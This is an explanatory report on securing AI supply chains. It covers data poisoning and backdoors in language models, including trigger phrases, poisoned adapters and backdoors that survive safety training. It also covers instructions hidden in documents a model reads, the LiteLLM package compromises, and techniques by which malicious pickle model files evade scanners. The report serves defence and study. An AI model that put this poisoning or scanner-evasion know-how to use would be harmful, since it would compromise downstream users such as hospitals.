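# Securing the supply chains of AI systems: the methods and how ready they are

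## What an AI supply chain is and how its security is judged

The supply chain of an artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of all the data, models, software, hardware and services needed to build and run it, together with their suppliers. Supply chain security means preventing attackers from tampering with these things on their way to the user, and detecting tampering when prevention fails. Many of the methods developed over the years to secure the supply chains of ordinary software also work for AI. But they are less suited to the very large collections of training data that AI systems also depend on, and to the models developers derive from that data.

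NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of eight countries, divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Data means both the text or images a model learns from and the documents a finished system looks up while it answers. A model is stored as one or more files of weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Software includes the frameworks developers use to train models, the programs that load the weights and answer requests, and the many libraries both depend on. Infrastructure covers computing clusters, storage and cloud accounts. Hardware is mainly graphics processors (GPUs), with their firmware and drivers. Third-party services range from rented storage to a complete model that a provider runs on its own machines.

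Other reports divide the supply chain a little differently. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) uses four parts (data, model, application and infrastructure), while Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) makes hardware a separate layer. Whichever division they use, organisations seem to have trouble identifying what is in their own supply chains. In a survey that Plexal and the Oxford centre ran before a workshop on the subject, 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered, so the figure probably represents 14 people and is an indication at best.

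### One model, from source to hospital

Suppose that a company releases an open-weight language model, which means that anyone may download the weights. A medical software vendor takes the model and fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on a smaller and more specialised dataset, so that it drafts clinical notes. The vendor then installs the result on a hospital's own servers. Hospitals like this arrangement because patient records need not leave the building. The 2026 review *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* calls it a viable option and mentions hospitals in Japan that already use language models on internal servers for documentation. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, collected announcements by Chinese hospitals from early 2025 and found local installation to be the usual choice. One of their cases is close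 to the example here: the First Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University and the vendor Digital Health China built a specialised model for peritoneal dialysis around DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. (Two of the paper's authors work for that vendor.)

The chain starts with the crawler that collects text from the web for the original developer. An attacker can enter here without breaking into anything, by publishing pages for the crawler to find. Planting material in training data to change the resulting model is called data poisoning. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which medical misinformation in just 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) made a model more likely to write medically harmful text.

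Next the developer uploads the weights to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models. Another attacker can download the weights, alter them and upload the altered copy. Goh and colleagues mention Rank-One Model Editing, a technique that changes the weights directly and could let an attacker insert false information without changing the model's benchmark scores. A vendor who downloaded this copy and ran the usual tests would not detect the change.

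The vendor's engineers now fine-tune the model on their own data, which gives attackers another way to tamper with it. According to work that Goh and colleagues cite, 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's answers whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the input. Hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears is called a backdoor. The vendor cannot count on fine-tuning to remove earlier backdoors, since researchers at Anthropic found that backdoors could survive it and the other common forms of safety training. Some vendors will skip full fine-tuning and attach an adapter, a small file of additional weights, which they may also have downloaded from a hub. The 2026 review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* warns that an attacker can put a backdoor in the adapter alone, and that repositories still lack strong provenance, signing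 and automated backdoor checks.

The weights sit in storage between these stages. Different teams typically handle each stage and keep the models in separate places, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, so a careless permission setting could let an insider change the weights without anybody downstream noticing. The vendor then probably quantizes the model, storing its weights at lower precision to make it smaller and cheaper to run, and packages it with serving software. That software includes open-source packages by many authors, and one compromised package can expose a whole installation, as happened to users of the LiteLLM library in 2026. Finally, the hospital's technicians install everything on GPU servers whose drivers and firmware come from other suppliers. The supply chain continues after deployment, because the running model reads imported notes and outside documents, and anyone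 who can edit one can hide instructions in it.

A vendor usually has more than one customer, and a poisoned model could reach all of them because each receives the same file. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) estimate that a poisoned commercial model for medicine could affect 50 to 200 institutions at the same time, though they base this number on a hypothetical scenario, not a real incident. Most of the opportunities to tamper with a model come well before it reaches a hospital, where staff see only the package and whatever documentation comes with it.

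### Hash, digital signature, provenance and attestation

Four ideas from software security describe what that paperwork can establish. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. By the definition of NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash. With the common SHA-256 function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by one bit, begins 185f8db3. The same function works on a file of several hundred gigabytes. If the vendor publishes the hash of its weights, the hospital can compute the hash of what it received and compare the two.

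Comparing hashes doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the vendor's download page, since they can replace both the file and its published hash. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys, one that the vendor keeps secret and a matching one that it publishes. The vendor's software computes the signature from the hash and the secret key, and anyone with the published key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The attacker lacks the secret key, so the forged file fails the check.

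An artifact is any stored object that people pass along the chain, such as a dataset, a model file or a software package. Its provenance is the record of where it came from and how its makers produced it. In the example, the record might list the base model with hash B and the dataset with hash C as the sources of the weights with hash A, along with the training script and date. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification that grades the protection of software builds, describes provenance as verifiable information on where, when and how an artifact was produced. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact or the process that produced it. SLSA gives a signed provenance record as an example, but a laboratory could also attest that a model passed some test.

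Suppose a vendor's employee fine-tunes the model on a dataset that the hospital never approved. The hash and signature are both valid, since the vendor did sign this file. The hospital can still detect the substitution from the provenance record, because the dataset's hash is not the one it expects, provided that the software that wrote the record recorded the dataset accurately. Suppose instead that the attacker poisoned the web pages before the original developer collected them. Then every check succeeds. NCSC New Zealand notes that hashes and signatures verify data's integrity against the source but don't detect modifications made before publication. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an attacker who takes over a training cluster can produce a backdoored model with a valid chain of attestations, so attestation moves trust from the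 artifact to whoever signs for it. Attestation is still useful, because a hospital can hold a named signatory to account more easily than an unknown uploader.

### Artifacts that people can read, and trained ones

Reviewers can tell how some parts of an AI system will behave by reading them, but this does not work for the parts produced by training. Cesarano and Monperrus, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, distinguish between symbolic and trained artifacts. Symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts, prompt templates and container images (software packaged with everything it needs to run), specify behaviour through explicit logic. A reviewer can therefore detect an attack by finding, for example, a line in a script that sends patient records to an unknown address. Trained artifacts are the weights and everything developers derive from them, including adapters, quantized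 versions and merged models. Their behaviour results from training and, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, "cannot be inferred from inspection alone". The largest version of DeepSeek-R1 consists of 671 billion numbers, and the model's knowledge is spread across them, so a reviewer cannot look in one place to find out what it will say about a drug dose.

The paper overstates the contrast between symbolic and trained artifacts in one respect. It says the supply chain can "diff, audit, and hash-verify" only the symbolic ones, but hashing works on any file, and the paper accepts elsewhere that a model's hash authenticates the file. A hash can confirm that a hospital has the right file, but not what the file does. Somebody can read a script to find that out, whereas trained weights have to be run, and a backdoor is designed to stay hidden during ordinary tests.

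### How large the software part is

Being able to read an artifact also doesn't guarantee that anyone will. To find out how much software an AI system depends on, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of open-source projects covering data collection, training, serving and the infrastructure they share. They listed the roles such a system needs, such as a training orchestrator or a model registry, and used a language model to help propose candidates for each. They kept a candidate only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. Then they checked that every role had at least one project and pinned each project to a released version.

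The result has 48 projects, which declare 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Including the packages that those depend on in turn, the total is 11,508. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, so an operator takes on nearly four lines of dependency code for every line it chose directly. A full-time reviewer reading a thousand lines an hour would need almost two hundred years to read all of the roughly 392 million lines. More than half of the directly chosen code, 51 million lines, belongs to the shared infrastructure (containers, build systems, monitoring) that all the other layers depend on, so a compromise there can affect data, training and serving together.

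The count is too low in some respects and too high in others. It includes the direct dependencies of C and C++ components but not the indirect ones, and the dependency graph omits links that appear only at run time, such as the GPU drivers a program loads or its calls to the Linux kernel. Weights, datasets and chips are also excluded. But the stack covers every role, from crawling to monitoring, and a hospital that only runs a finished model would install a fraction of it. The figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate for a whole chain, and it does not measure how many of those lines are dangerous.

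Cesarano and Monperrus also name four properties that ordinary software can largely have and that AI systems lack. Verifiability is missing because outsiders cannot confirm that a set of weights is what its producer claims, since repeating a training run yields different weights. Versioning is missing because no tool records which parts work together, for example that an adapter fits only the exact model it was trained on, and because the provider of a hosted model can replace it without letting customers return to the old version. Observability is missing because an AI system with a changed component tends to keep giving plausible answers where an ordinary program would crash. Traceability is missing because nobody can list everything an artifact was made from or used to make. When investigators found child sexual abuse material in the image dataset LAION-5B in 2023, there was no automatic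 way to find the models trained on the dataset. The line counts are measurements, but the argument for the four gaps rests on such cases, without data on how often each gap causes harm.

### What developers report

Some evidence on frequency comes from the people who build these systems. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used keyword searches and a trained text classifier to find 312,868 public discussions that seemed to concern security on Hugging Face and GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. They read a random sample of 753 by hand (368 from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub) and sorted the contents into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. One discussion can mention several of either.

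| Where the problem or the solution lies | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own software and systems | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and dependencies | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

So more than four fifths of the problems are the familiar software kind. The largest group, with 325 mentions, is incompatibility between files, frameworks or machines. Nguyen and colleagues count these incompatibilities, which many people would call bugs, because their definition of a security issue includes accidents that make a system unavailable. Unsafe model files, which can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads them, were mentioned 85 times.

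Developers write about the problems they notice, and a backdoor that works as intended goes unnoticed, so these discussions don't show that data and models are the safe part of the chain. This bias is a weaker explanation for the right-hand column, which covers solutions. For dependencies, developers suggested concrete remedies, such as upgrading a vulnerable package or checking a file's hash at installation. For data, the sample has six mentions of a solution, all concerned with preventing leaks of sensitive information and none with preventing data poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers have proposed defences for models and data that have yet to become practical tools. The sample covers only open-source projects. It also draws about equally on GitHub and Hugging Face, although GitHub supplied some 97% of the discussions in the full collection, so the pooled totals greatly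 overrepresent Hugging Face.

### Four questions about readiness

The same discussions also describe problems with the security tools themselves. In one, users of a detector for malicious prompts reported that misspelled prompts got past it. In another, a scanner flagged a harmless model file. NCSC New Zealand likewise observes that the effectiveness of the new security tools "can be hard to verify" and advises users to assess them before relying on them. This reference makes that assessment using four questions of its own, which no standards body has issued.

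1. Is the method specified, in a public document precise enough for two parties to apply it in the same way?
2. Is it in general use, outside its inventors' own projects?
3. Has anyone tested it against an attacker who knows how it works?
4. Do users check its results?

A method can do well on the first two questions and badly on the others. Doing well on the third takes more than a good detection rate on known attacks, because an attacker who can obtain a scanner can test variants against it privately until one gets through. The fourth concerns people and procedures as much as technology. If the hospital's installation script never verifies the vendor's signature, the signature does not make the hospital any safer. The answers can also differ along a single chain. The vendor in the example might check the signature on every software package it installs but still accept an adapter from a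 hub based on its name and download count.

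## The LiteLLM compromises of 2026: securing software packages and build systems

Twice in 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to language models. In March they stole an upload token and published the packages themselves. In October they made the project's own release system build, sign and publish a malicious version, even though LiteLLM had rebuilt that system after the March attack. Several standard defences were missing in March but in place by October, so the two incidents show fairly well what each defence can do.

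### What LiteLLM does and why attackers want it

Every provider of language models has its own interface, so an application written for one often needs changes to work with another. LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 model interfaces in OpenAI's format, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users. Companies also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that handles the model requests of all their applications and tracks each team's spending. The gateway stores the company's API keys, the secret strings that providers use to identify paying customers, in one database. Anyone who breaks into the server can take the keys for every provider the company uses.

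Criminals use such keys to run models at the victim's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Many gateways are easy targets already. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required none. But an attacker who can alter the library doesn't need to look for careless owners, because the malicious code arrives with the next installation. It also runs with the permissions of whoever installs it, so on a developer's laptop or a build server it can read passwords that have nothing to do with language models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's installations at 15 to 20 million a week. (PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the public site from which most Python programmers get their packages.)

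### March 2026: a stolen upload token

The March attack began in another project, Trivy, an open-source scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities in software. According to Akamai, a group called TeamPCP exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository to steal an access token, then used it about three weeks later, on 19 March, to publish a malicious version of the scanner.

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build system, the servers that test each new version and package it for release. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three causes of the compromise that followed. The build did not specify a Trivy version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing. Trivy only needed to read code, but it could also read the token for uploading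 packages to PyPI.

The attackers used this token to bypass LiteLLM's build system and upload two packages directly on 24 March, version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's. In version 1.82.8 it also ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, and this led to its discovery. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the malware kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a system at the company FutureSearch, whose researchers discovered the compromise at 11:48. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon confirmed the malicious code with help from the AI model Claude and then reported it to PyPI. The attackers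 then flooded the public discussion with automated comments and used maintainers' accounts to close it.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible, since PyPI removed the packages and a 40-minute exposure would have ended before FutureSearch noticed anything. The two versions had more than 119,000 downloads. At its usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would have had about 258,000 installations during the period PyPI gives. PyPI compares these totals to estimate that 40% to 50% of installations simply fetched the newest version. There must have been fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems often install the same package many times a day.

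The stolen credentials gave the attackers access to other projects. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that compromised the package of Telnyx, a communications company, three days later. Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members of TeamPCP.

### October 2026: a genuine release of a malicious package

LiteLLM had a new build system running within a week of the March attack. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) lists isolated environments for tests and scans, a separate repository for releases, and trusted publishing, which replaces permanent upload tokens with short-lived ones. These measures closed the route the attackers had used.

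The October attack began differently, with a leaked key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), written with the company's director of security, traces it to 27 May, when somebody committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an unknown attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights. It also let the attacker skip GitHub's two-factor checks.

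That evening the attacker ran workflows that collected two engineers' tokens, and deleted the records of those runs minutes later. Eleven days later, on 21 October, the attacker tried to change the release repository to fetch LiteLLM's source code from a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker could not get the required approvals, so used the owner's token to disable the approval requirement and push the change. The attacker then started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

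LiteLLM 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and Docker images followed seven minutes later. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malware stole cloud credentials, browser passwords and the provider keys in the gateway's database. It also installed a program that fetched new code from the attacker every hour. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM says it learned of the attack shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, an hour and 44 minutes after its release, and LiteLLM had removed the images by 14:20.

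The first report came after 27 minutes, compared with 79 in March, but the time from report to removal hardly changed (77 minutes, compared with 72 in March). *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote on 26 October.

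### Lockfiles and release delays

The simplest defence for users is to install only versions they have chosen. A lockfile records the exact version and hash of every package an application needs, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects any file whose hash differs. Both attacks used new version numbers, so anyone who installed from an existing lockfile was safe. LangWatch's *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* credits lockfiles with keeping the March release out of the company's products. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected in March because its developers had pinned its dependencies to fixed versions. In October, the compromised release system built the Docker images, so users who requested the "latest" or "main-stable" image could receive the malware.

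A publisher can move a label such as "latest" from one file to another, and can sometimes move version labels too. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the attackers poisoned 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows. Developers who had pinned the add-on by tag could therefore receive malicious code, but those who had pinned it by hash could not. Pinning by version number alone left a smaller gap on PyPI, where a project could add new files to an old release. Larson of the Python Software Foundation announced that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, but knew of no attack that had used this gap.

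Lockfiles don't help on the day of an upgrade. A developer who updated one during either attack would have recorded the malware's hash as the correct one, and later installations would have accepted the malware for as long as a copy was available. Release delays are meant to prevent this. The user sets the installer to ignore any release less than, say, three days old, which gives other people time to find malware. PyPI removed the malicious versions in less than three hours both times, so even a one-day delay would have kept them out. LiteLLM could probably have protected itself the same way, since the attack on Trivy was public by 20 March, one day after it happened.

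Waiting to install new versions delays security fixes. This matters for LiteLLM, which has had several serious vulnerabilities of its own. The company now gives the most severe fixes to users of a private registry first, arguing that attackers with AI agents can turn a public patch into an attack before everyone has upgraded. Some update tools exempt security fixes from the delay. Delays also work only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. The discovery in March depended on a mistake by the attackers, and malware that did nothing for a week would get past a three-day delay unless researchers found it by reading the code. Neither attacker tried this, perhaps because so many users install new versions immediately.

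### Trusted publishing and two-person approval

Lockfiles and delays protect only the users who adopt them, but trusted publishing, which the project adopts, protects all its users if it works. The project tells PyPI in advance which repository and workflow may publish its package. When that workflow runs, the build platform gives it a signed statement of the workflow's identity, which PyPI exchanges for an upload token that soon expires. The project therefore doesn't have to store a permanent token that an attacker could steal.

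Trusted publishing would have blocked the direct uploads in March if LiteLLM had also deleted its old tokens. It might not have been enough by itself, however, because the malicious scanner shared an environment with the publishing step and could perhaps have requested a new token from there. The isolated environments that LiteLLM introduced at the same time therefore matter as well. Trusted publishing made no difference in October because the upload came from the workflow that LiteLLM had registered, so PyPI accepted it.

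Two-person approval is meant to stop someone with a single stolen account from publishing anything. Such a rule in LiteLLM's build system would not have helped in March, because the attackers never used that system. By October, an engineer normally had to start each release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. Earlier in the week of the October attack, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to release more often, allowing any engineer to approve a release that another had started. As a result, one attacker met the requirement by using two stolen tokens.

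The stricter rule would have forced the attacker to take another conspicuous step. But Wang concedes that the owner's token was enough to relax or remove the rule, and the attacker had already disabled one restriction and nobody intervened before the release. Approval protects against a stolen owner account only if that account cannot switch it off. For example, PyPI could in principle require a second approval itself, which an attacker who controlled only the GitHub organisation could not remove.

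### SLSA levels and in-toto attestations

SLSA, the grading scheme for software builds, has three levels above a baseline of no protection. At level 1, the build produces a provenance record, which anyone with access to it may be able to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates each build from the others and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

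in-toto, a framework that began as university research, covers the whole sequence from source code to finished package. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys allowed to perform each one, and how the output of one step must match the input of the next. Whoever performs a step signs an attestation with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A program on the user's side then checks these attestations against the layout. SLSA records use in-toto's attestation format, so the two work together.

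The March packages came from outside LiteLLM's build system and could not have carried a valid SLSA level 2 provenance record from it, so a user who required one would have rejected them. In October the record would have been valid, because LiteLLM's own workflow built the package. SLSA's list of threats includes this case, a build from an unofficial copy of the source, and the remedy is to compare the source address in the record with the expected one. A program would detect the extra hyphen in "Berri-AI", which a person might miss. However, LiteLLM protected its release credentials by keeping the release workflow in a separate repository, and a provenance record may list only that repository as the source and omit the code that the workflow fetched from elsewhere.

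A strict in-toto layout would probably have protected anyone who checked the October release against it. Such a layout could require maintainers to sign the hashes of the source files with keys kept on hardware devices, and require the build's input to match those hashes. The attacker had the engineers' GitHub tokens but not such keys. The monitoring company Datadog has used this kind of arrangement for part of its software since 2019. It takes a lot of discipline, because maintainers have to sign every release and replace lost keys safely.

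Users can also compare a package with its public source code, a precaution that *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* highlighted after the March attack. Singh did this for version 1.107.0 and found files that were not in any public commit. But Singh also found small differences in two legitimate releases, where the release process had apparently added a line to four configuration files. An automatic comparison would have to allow for such edits to avoid false alarms.

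### Whom the user has to trust

LiteLLM later wrote that its own release pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature correctly identified the system that had released the software, but checking it would not have revealed the attack. The central difficulty with build provenance is that someone who verifies a record no longer needs to trust the download site, but must trust the build service, the workflow and everyone who can change the workflow. At LiteLLM, that meant anyone with the owner's token, and therefore anyone with the master key that had been public since May. Users could not have known this from the record. Cesarano and Monperrus make the same argument about training clusters, where rebuilding and comparing is not possible.

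Defenders of SLSA can reply that level 3 exists for this reason. That is a good reply to the March attack, in which a malicious tool inside the build read credentials it should never have been able to reach, but not to the October attack, in which the build service worked correctly and the attacker controlled its instructions. SLSA now has a separate set of levels for source code, with two-person review at the top, but a user who relies on them has to trust the people who administer the repository. Moving trust this way is still worthwhile, because a few build services are easier to guard than thousands of copies of a package, and a signed record in a public log would survive an attacker who deletes the build history, as the October attacker did.

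LiteLLM's later changes have the same limit. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, using Sigstore, a free signing service that issues short-lived certificates. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the verification command, which checks that the signer was the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. Attackers can no longer steal a permanent signing key, but someone who took over the release repository again and changed its main branch could still produce an image that passes the check.

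### How ready these methods are

These are the oldest methods in the field, and real attackers have tested several of them.

| Method | Specified? | In general use? | Tested against an attacker who knows it? | Do users check the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfiles with hashes | Yes | Partly | Held in both attacks, except during upgrades | Yes, the installer does it |
| Release delays | Only as installer settings | Unclear | Not against malware that waits | Yes, the installer does it |
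| Trusted publishing | Yes | Partly | Failed in October | PyPI checks each upload |
| Two-person approval | Mostly by each project | Varies | Failed in October | Yes, unless an administrator overrides it |
| SLSA provenance | Yes | Partly | Neither attack tested it | Often left to the user |
| in-toto layouts | Yes | Rarely | Neither attack tested them | Only with a verifier set up for the project |

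Users may have become more careful between the attacks, but the evidence is weak. Downloads of the malicious versions ran at about 780 a minute in March and 470 a minute in October, at a similar time of day. If LiteLLM's total traffic was about the same, fewer people were fetching the newest version automatically, but the two counts come from different organisations.

Checking provenance is less established than using lockfiles. PyPI describes its attestations as a signal that would draw scrutiny to an unusual release, which is weaker than a rule that blocks installation. LiteLLM's users have to run the signature command themselves or build it into their own systems.

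Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent the history of an AI model, which may have many parents in different organisations. This seems too strong a claim about the formats, since an attestation can list any number of inputs. It is harder to get every organisation in the chain to record its inputs and to confirm that the records are true.

For a company that uses packages like LiteLLM, the most dependable of these defences are currently lockfiles and waiting a few days before installing new releases. The company can set up both without waiting for its suppliers to improve, and together they would have kept out both malicious releases. The other methods depend on how well the supplier protects its accounts, which customers can rarely check.

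## Malicious model files on Hugging Face: scanners, safer formats and restricted loaders

A company that pins all its software packages can still run an attacker's code by opening a model file. Some file formats store code along with the weights, and many models come with small programs that prepare the text the model reads. Attackers have exploited both on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. Formats that hold only weights are already widespread and protect well against malicious code in the weights file, but somebody still has to check the programs that come with the model.

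### Why opening a pickle file can run code

In memory, a trained model is a set of linked Python objects, such as arrays of weights and the layers that use them. To share the model, a developer has to convert these objects into a file. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle, which can save almost any object. It writes a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python executes them when somebody loads the file.

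One of these instructions imports a function by name from any Python module on the computer. Another calls the function with arguments stored in the file. A legitimate model might import the function that builds an array and call it with the array's dimensions. A malicious model can instead import a function that runs operating system commands. The attacker's command runs during loading, with the permissions of whoever opened the file, and the model can work normally afterwards. Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PICKLEBALL*. Attackers have used malicious pickle models on Hugging Face to steal credentials and take remote control of victims' machines.

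Pickle is still common, partly because PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, relies on it. Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. The repositories with pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month, but 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered a safer format. The share may have changed since. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) still calls pickle the most popular format, but it relies on the same measurement.

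Companies now mostly release large language models in safer formats, but pickle can return when somebody fine-tunes them. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file to record the training settings. A vendor who chose DeepSeek-R1 for its safe format could therefore still receive a pickle file when downloading a fine-tuned version.

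### Scanners, safetensors and restricted loaders

Scanners look for malicious files before users open them. Most check the functions named in a file's pickle instructions against a blocklist of dangerous ones, without executing the instructions. ModelTracer, a research tool, instead loads the file and monitors the system calls that result, such as those that start a program or open a network connection. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models and displays their warnings.

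A safer format removes the need to recognise malicious instructions. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of how to divide them into arrays, but no instructions for Python to execute. Independent auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure. However, developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the same repository, where a program may still load it.

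Restricted loaders are for people who have to open pickle files. They execute the file's instructions but allow only the functions on an approved list, or allowlist. PyTorch's version, the weights-only loader, has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. Its list is short, and some legitimate models need functions that are not on it. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 contained a model that the loader rejected. Some libraries therefore turn the loader off. One is flair, a library for analysing text. Users of one flair model, which has more than a million downloads, have only Hugging Face's scanner to warn them, and the scanner marks this harmless model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that the model was safe.

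### PickleBall: an approved list for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to generate a suitable list for each library automatically. The user gives it the library's source code and the class, or type, of model to expect. PickleBall then works out what an honest model of that class could need:

1. It starts with the model's class and puts it in a queue.
2. If a class in the queue defines its own function for rebuilding objects, PickleBall allows files to import and call that function. It adds the types of data the function receives to the queue.
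3. If the class has no such function, PickleBall allows files to import the class itself. It adds the class's subclasses and the types of its components to the queue.
4. It repeats this until the queue is empty.

For example, the search for an image recognition model would lead from the model to its layers, then to their arrays. PickleBall makes the list before anyone opens the untrusted file, so the attacker can't influence it. Making the list took a median of 14 seconds per library.

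Benign files sometimes contain leftovers from training that PickleBall cannot infer from the source code. When a file imports something unapproved, PickleBall inserts a placeholder and reports an error only if the program later tries to use it. This let 12 flair models load even though they contained unexpected training data.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. They took 82 of the malicious models from earlier studies of Hugging Face and built the other two to get past scanners.

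| Defence | How it works | Malicious models stopped or flagged (of 84) | Harmless models blocked or flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist, reads the file | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Blocklist, watches the file load | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | One short allowlist | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |

Both restricted loaders stopped every malicious model. ModelScan missed some because they used functions that weren't on its blocklist or fetched more code while loading. ModelTracer missed nearly half, mainly because it does not treat reading and writing files as suspicious. The scanners probably miss a larger share in practice, because scanners, including ModelTracer itself, had already found nearly all the malicious models tested. This bias matters less for the loaders, which do not need to recognise an attack to stop it.

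The weights-only loader opened every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four, so whether it is practical depends almost entirely on which library a company uses. PickleBall blocked 51 harmless models, 44 of them from two versions of YOLO, an image recognition library. It blocked those 44 mostly because the files used inconsistent names for the same component, which better engineering could probably fix. PickleBall also blocked two speech models that the weights-only loader had opened.

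PickleBall's lists allow more functions than models need. Models from most of the libraries called two functions, while PickleBall allowed 61. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to do harm. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but have not ruled it out. They also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

### ShadowPickle: testing the defences with new attacks

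Pradhan and colleagues then designed attacks to get past scanners and allowlists. In each, the model file relies on code outside itself. One uses an existing public Python package that can run commands. Another uses a separate code file that the victim downloads with the model. In the last, the victim installs a package that replaces one of Python's own trusted modules with an altered copy.

The researchers added each attack to 1,000 popular text-generation models, which gave them 3,000 malicious files. They tested five openly available tools on these files and on 3,000 unaltered models.

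| Tool | Public package (of 1,000) | Separate code file (of 1,000) | Replaced module (of 1,000) | False alarms (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |

PickleScan and ModelScan detected nothing because the attacks avoided the functions on their blocklists. Adding the missing functions would help only until an attacker found another package, and Python's public index has more than a hundred that can run code. Fickling, which uses an allowlist, flagged every attack but also 94% of the unaltered models, so users would soon learn to ignore its warnings. ModelTracer did best overall. It monitors what the code does, which an attacker has fewer ways to disguise than a function's name.

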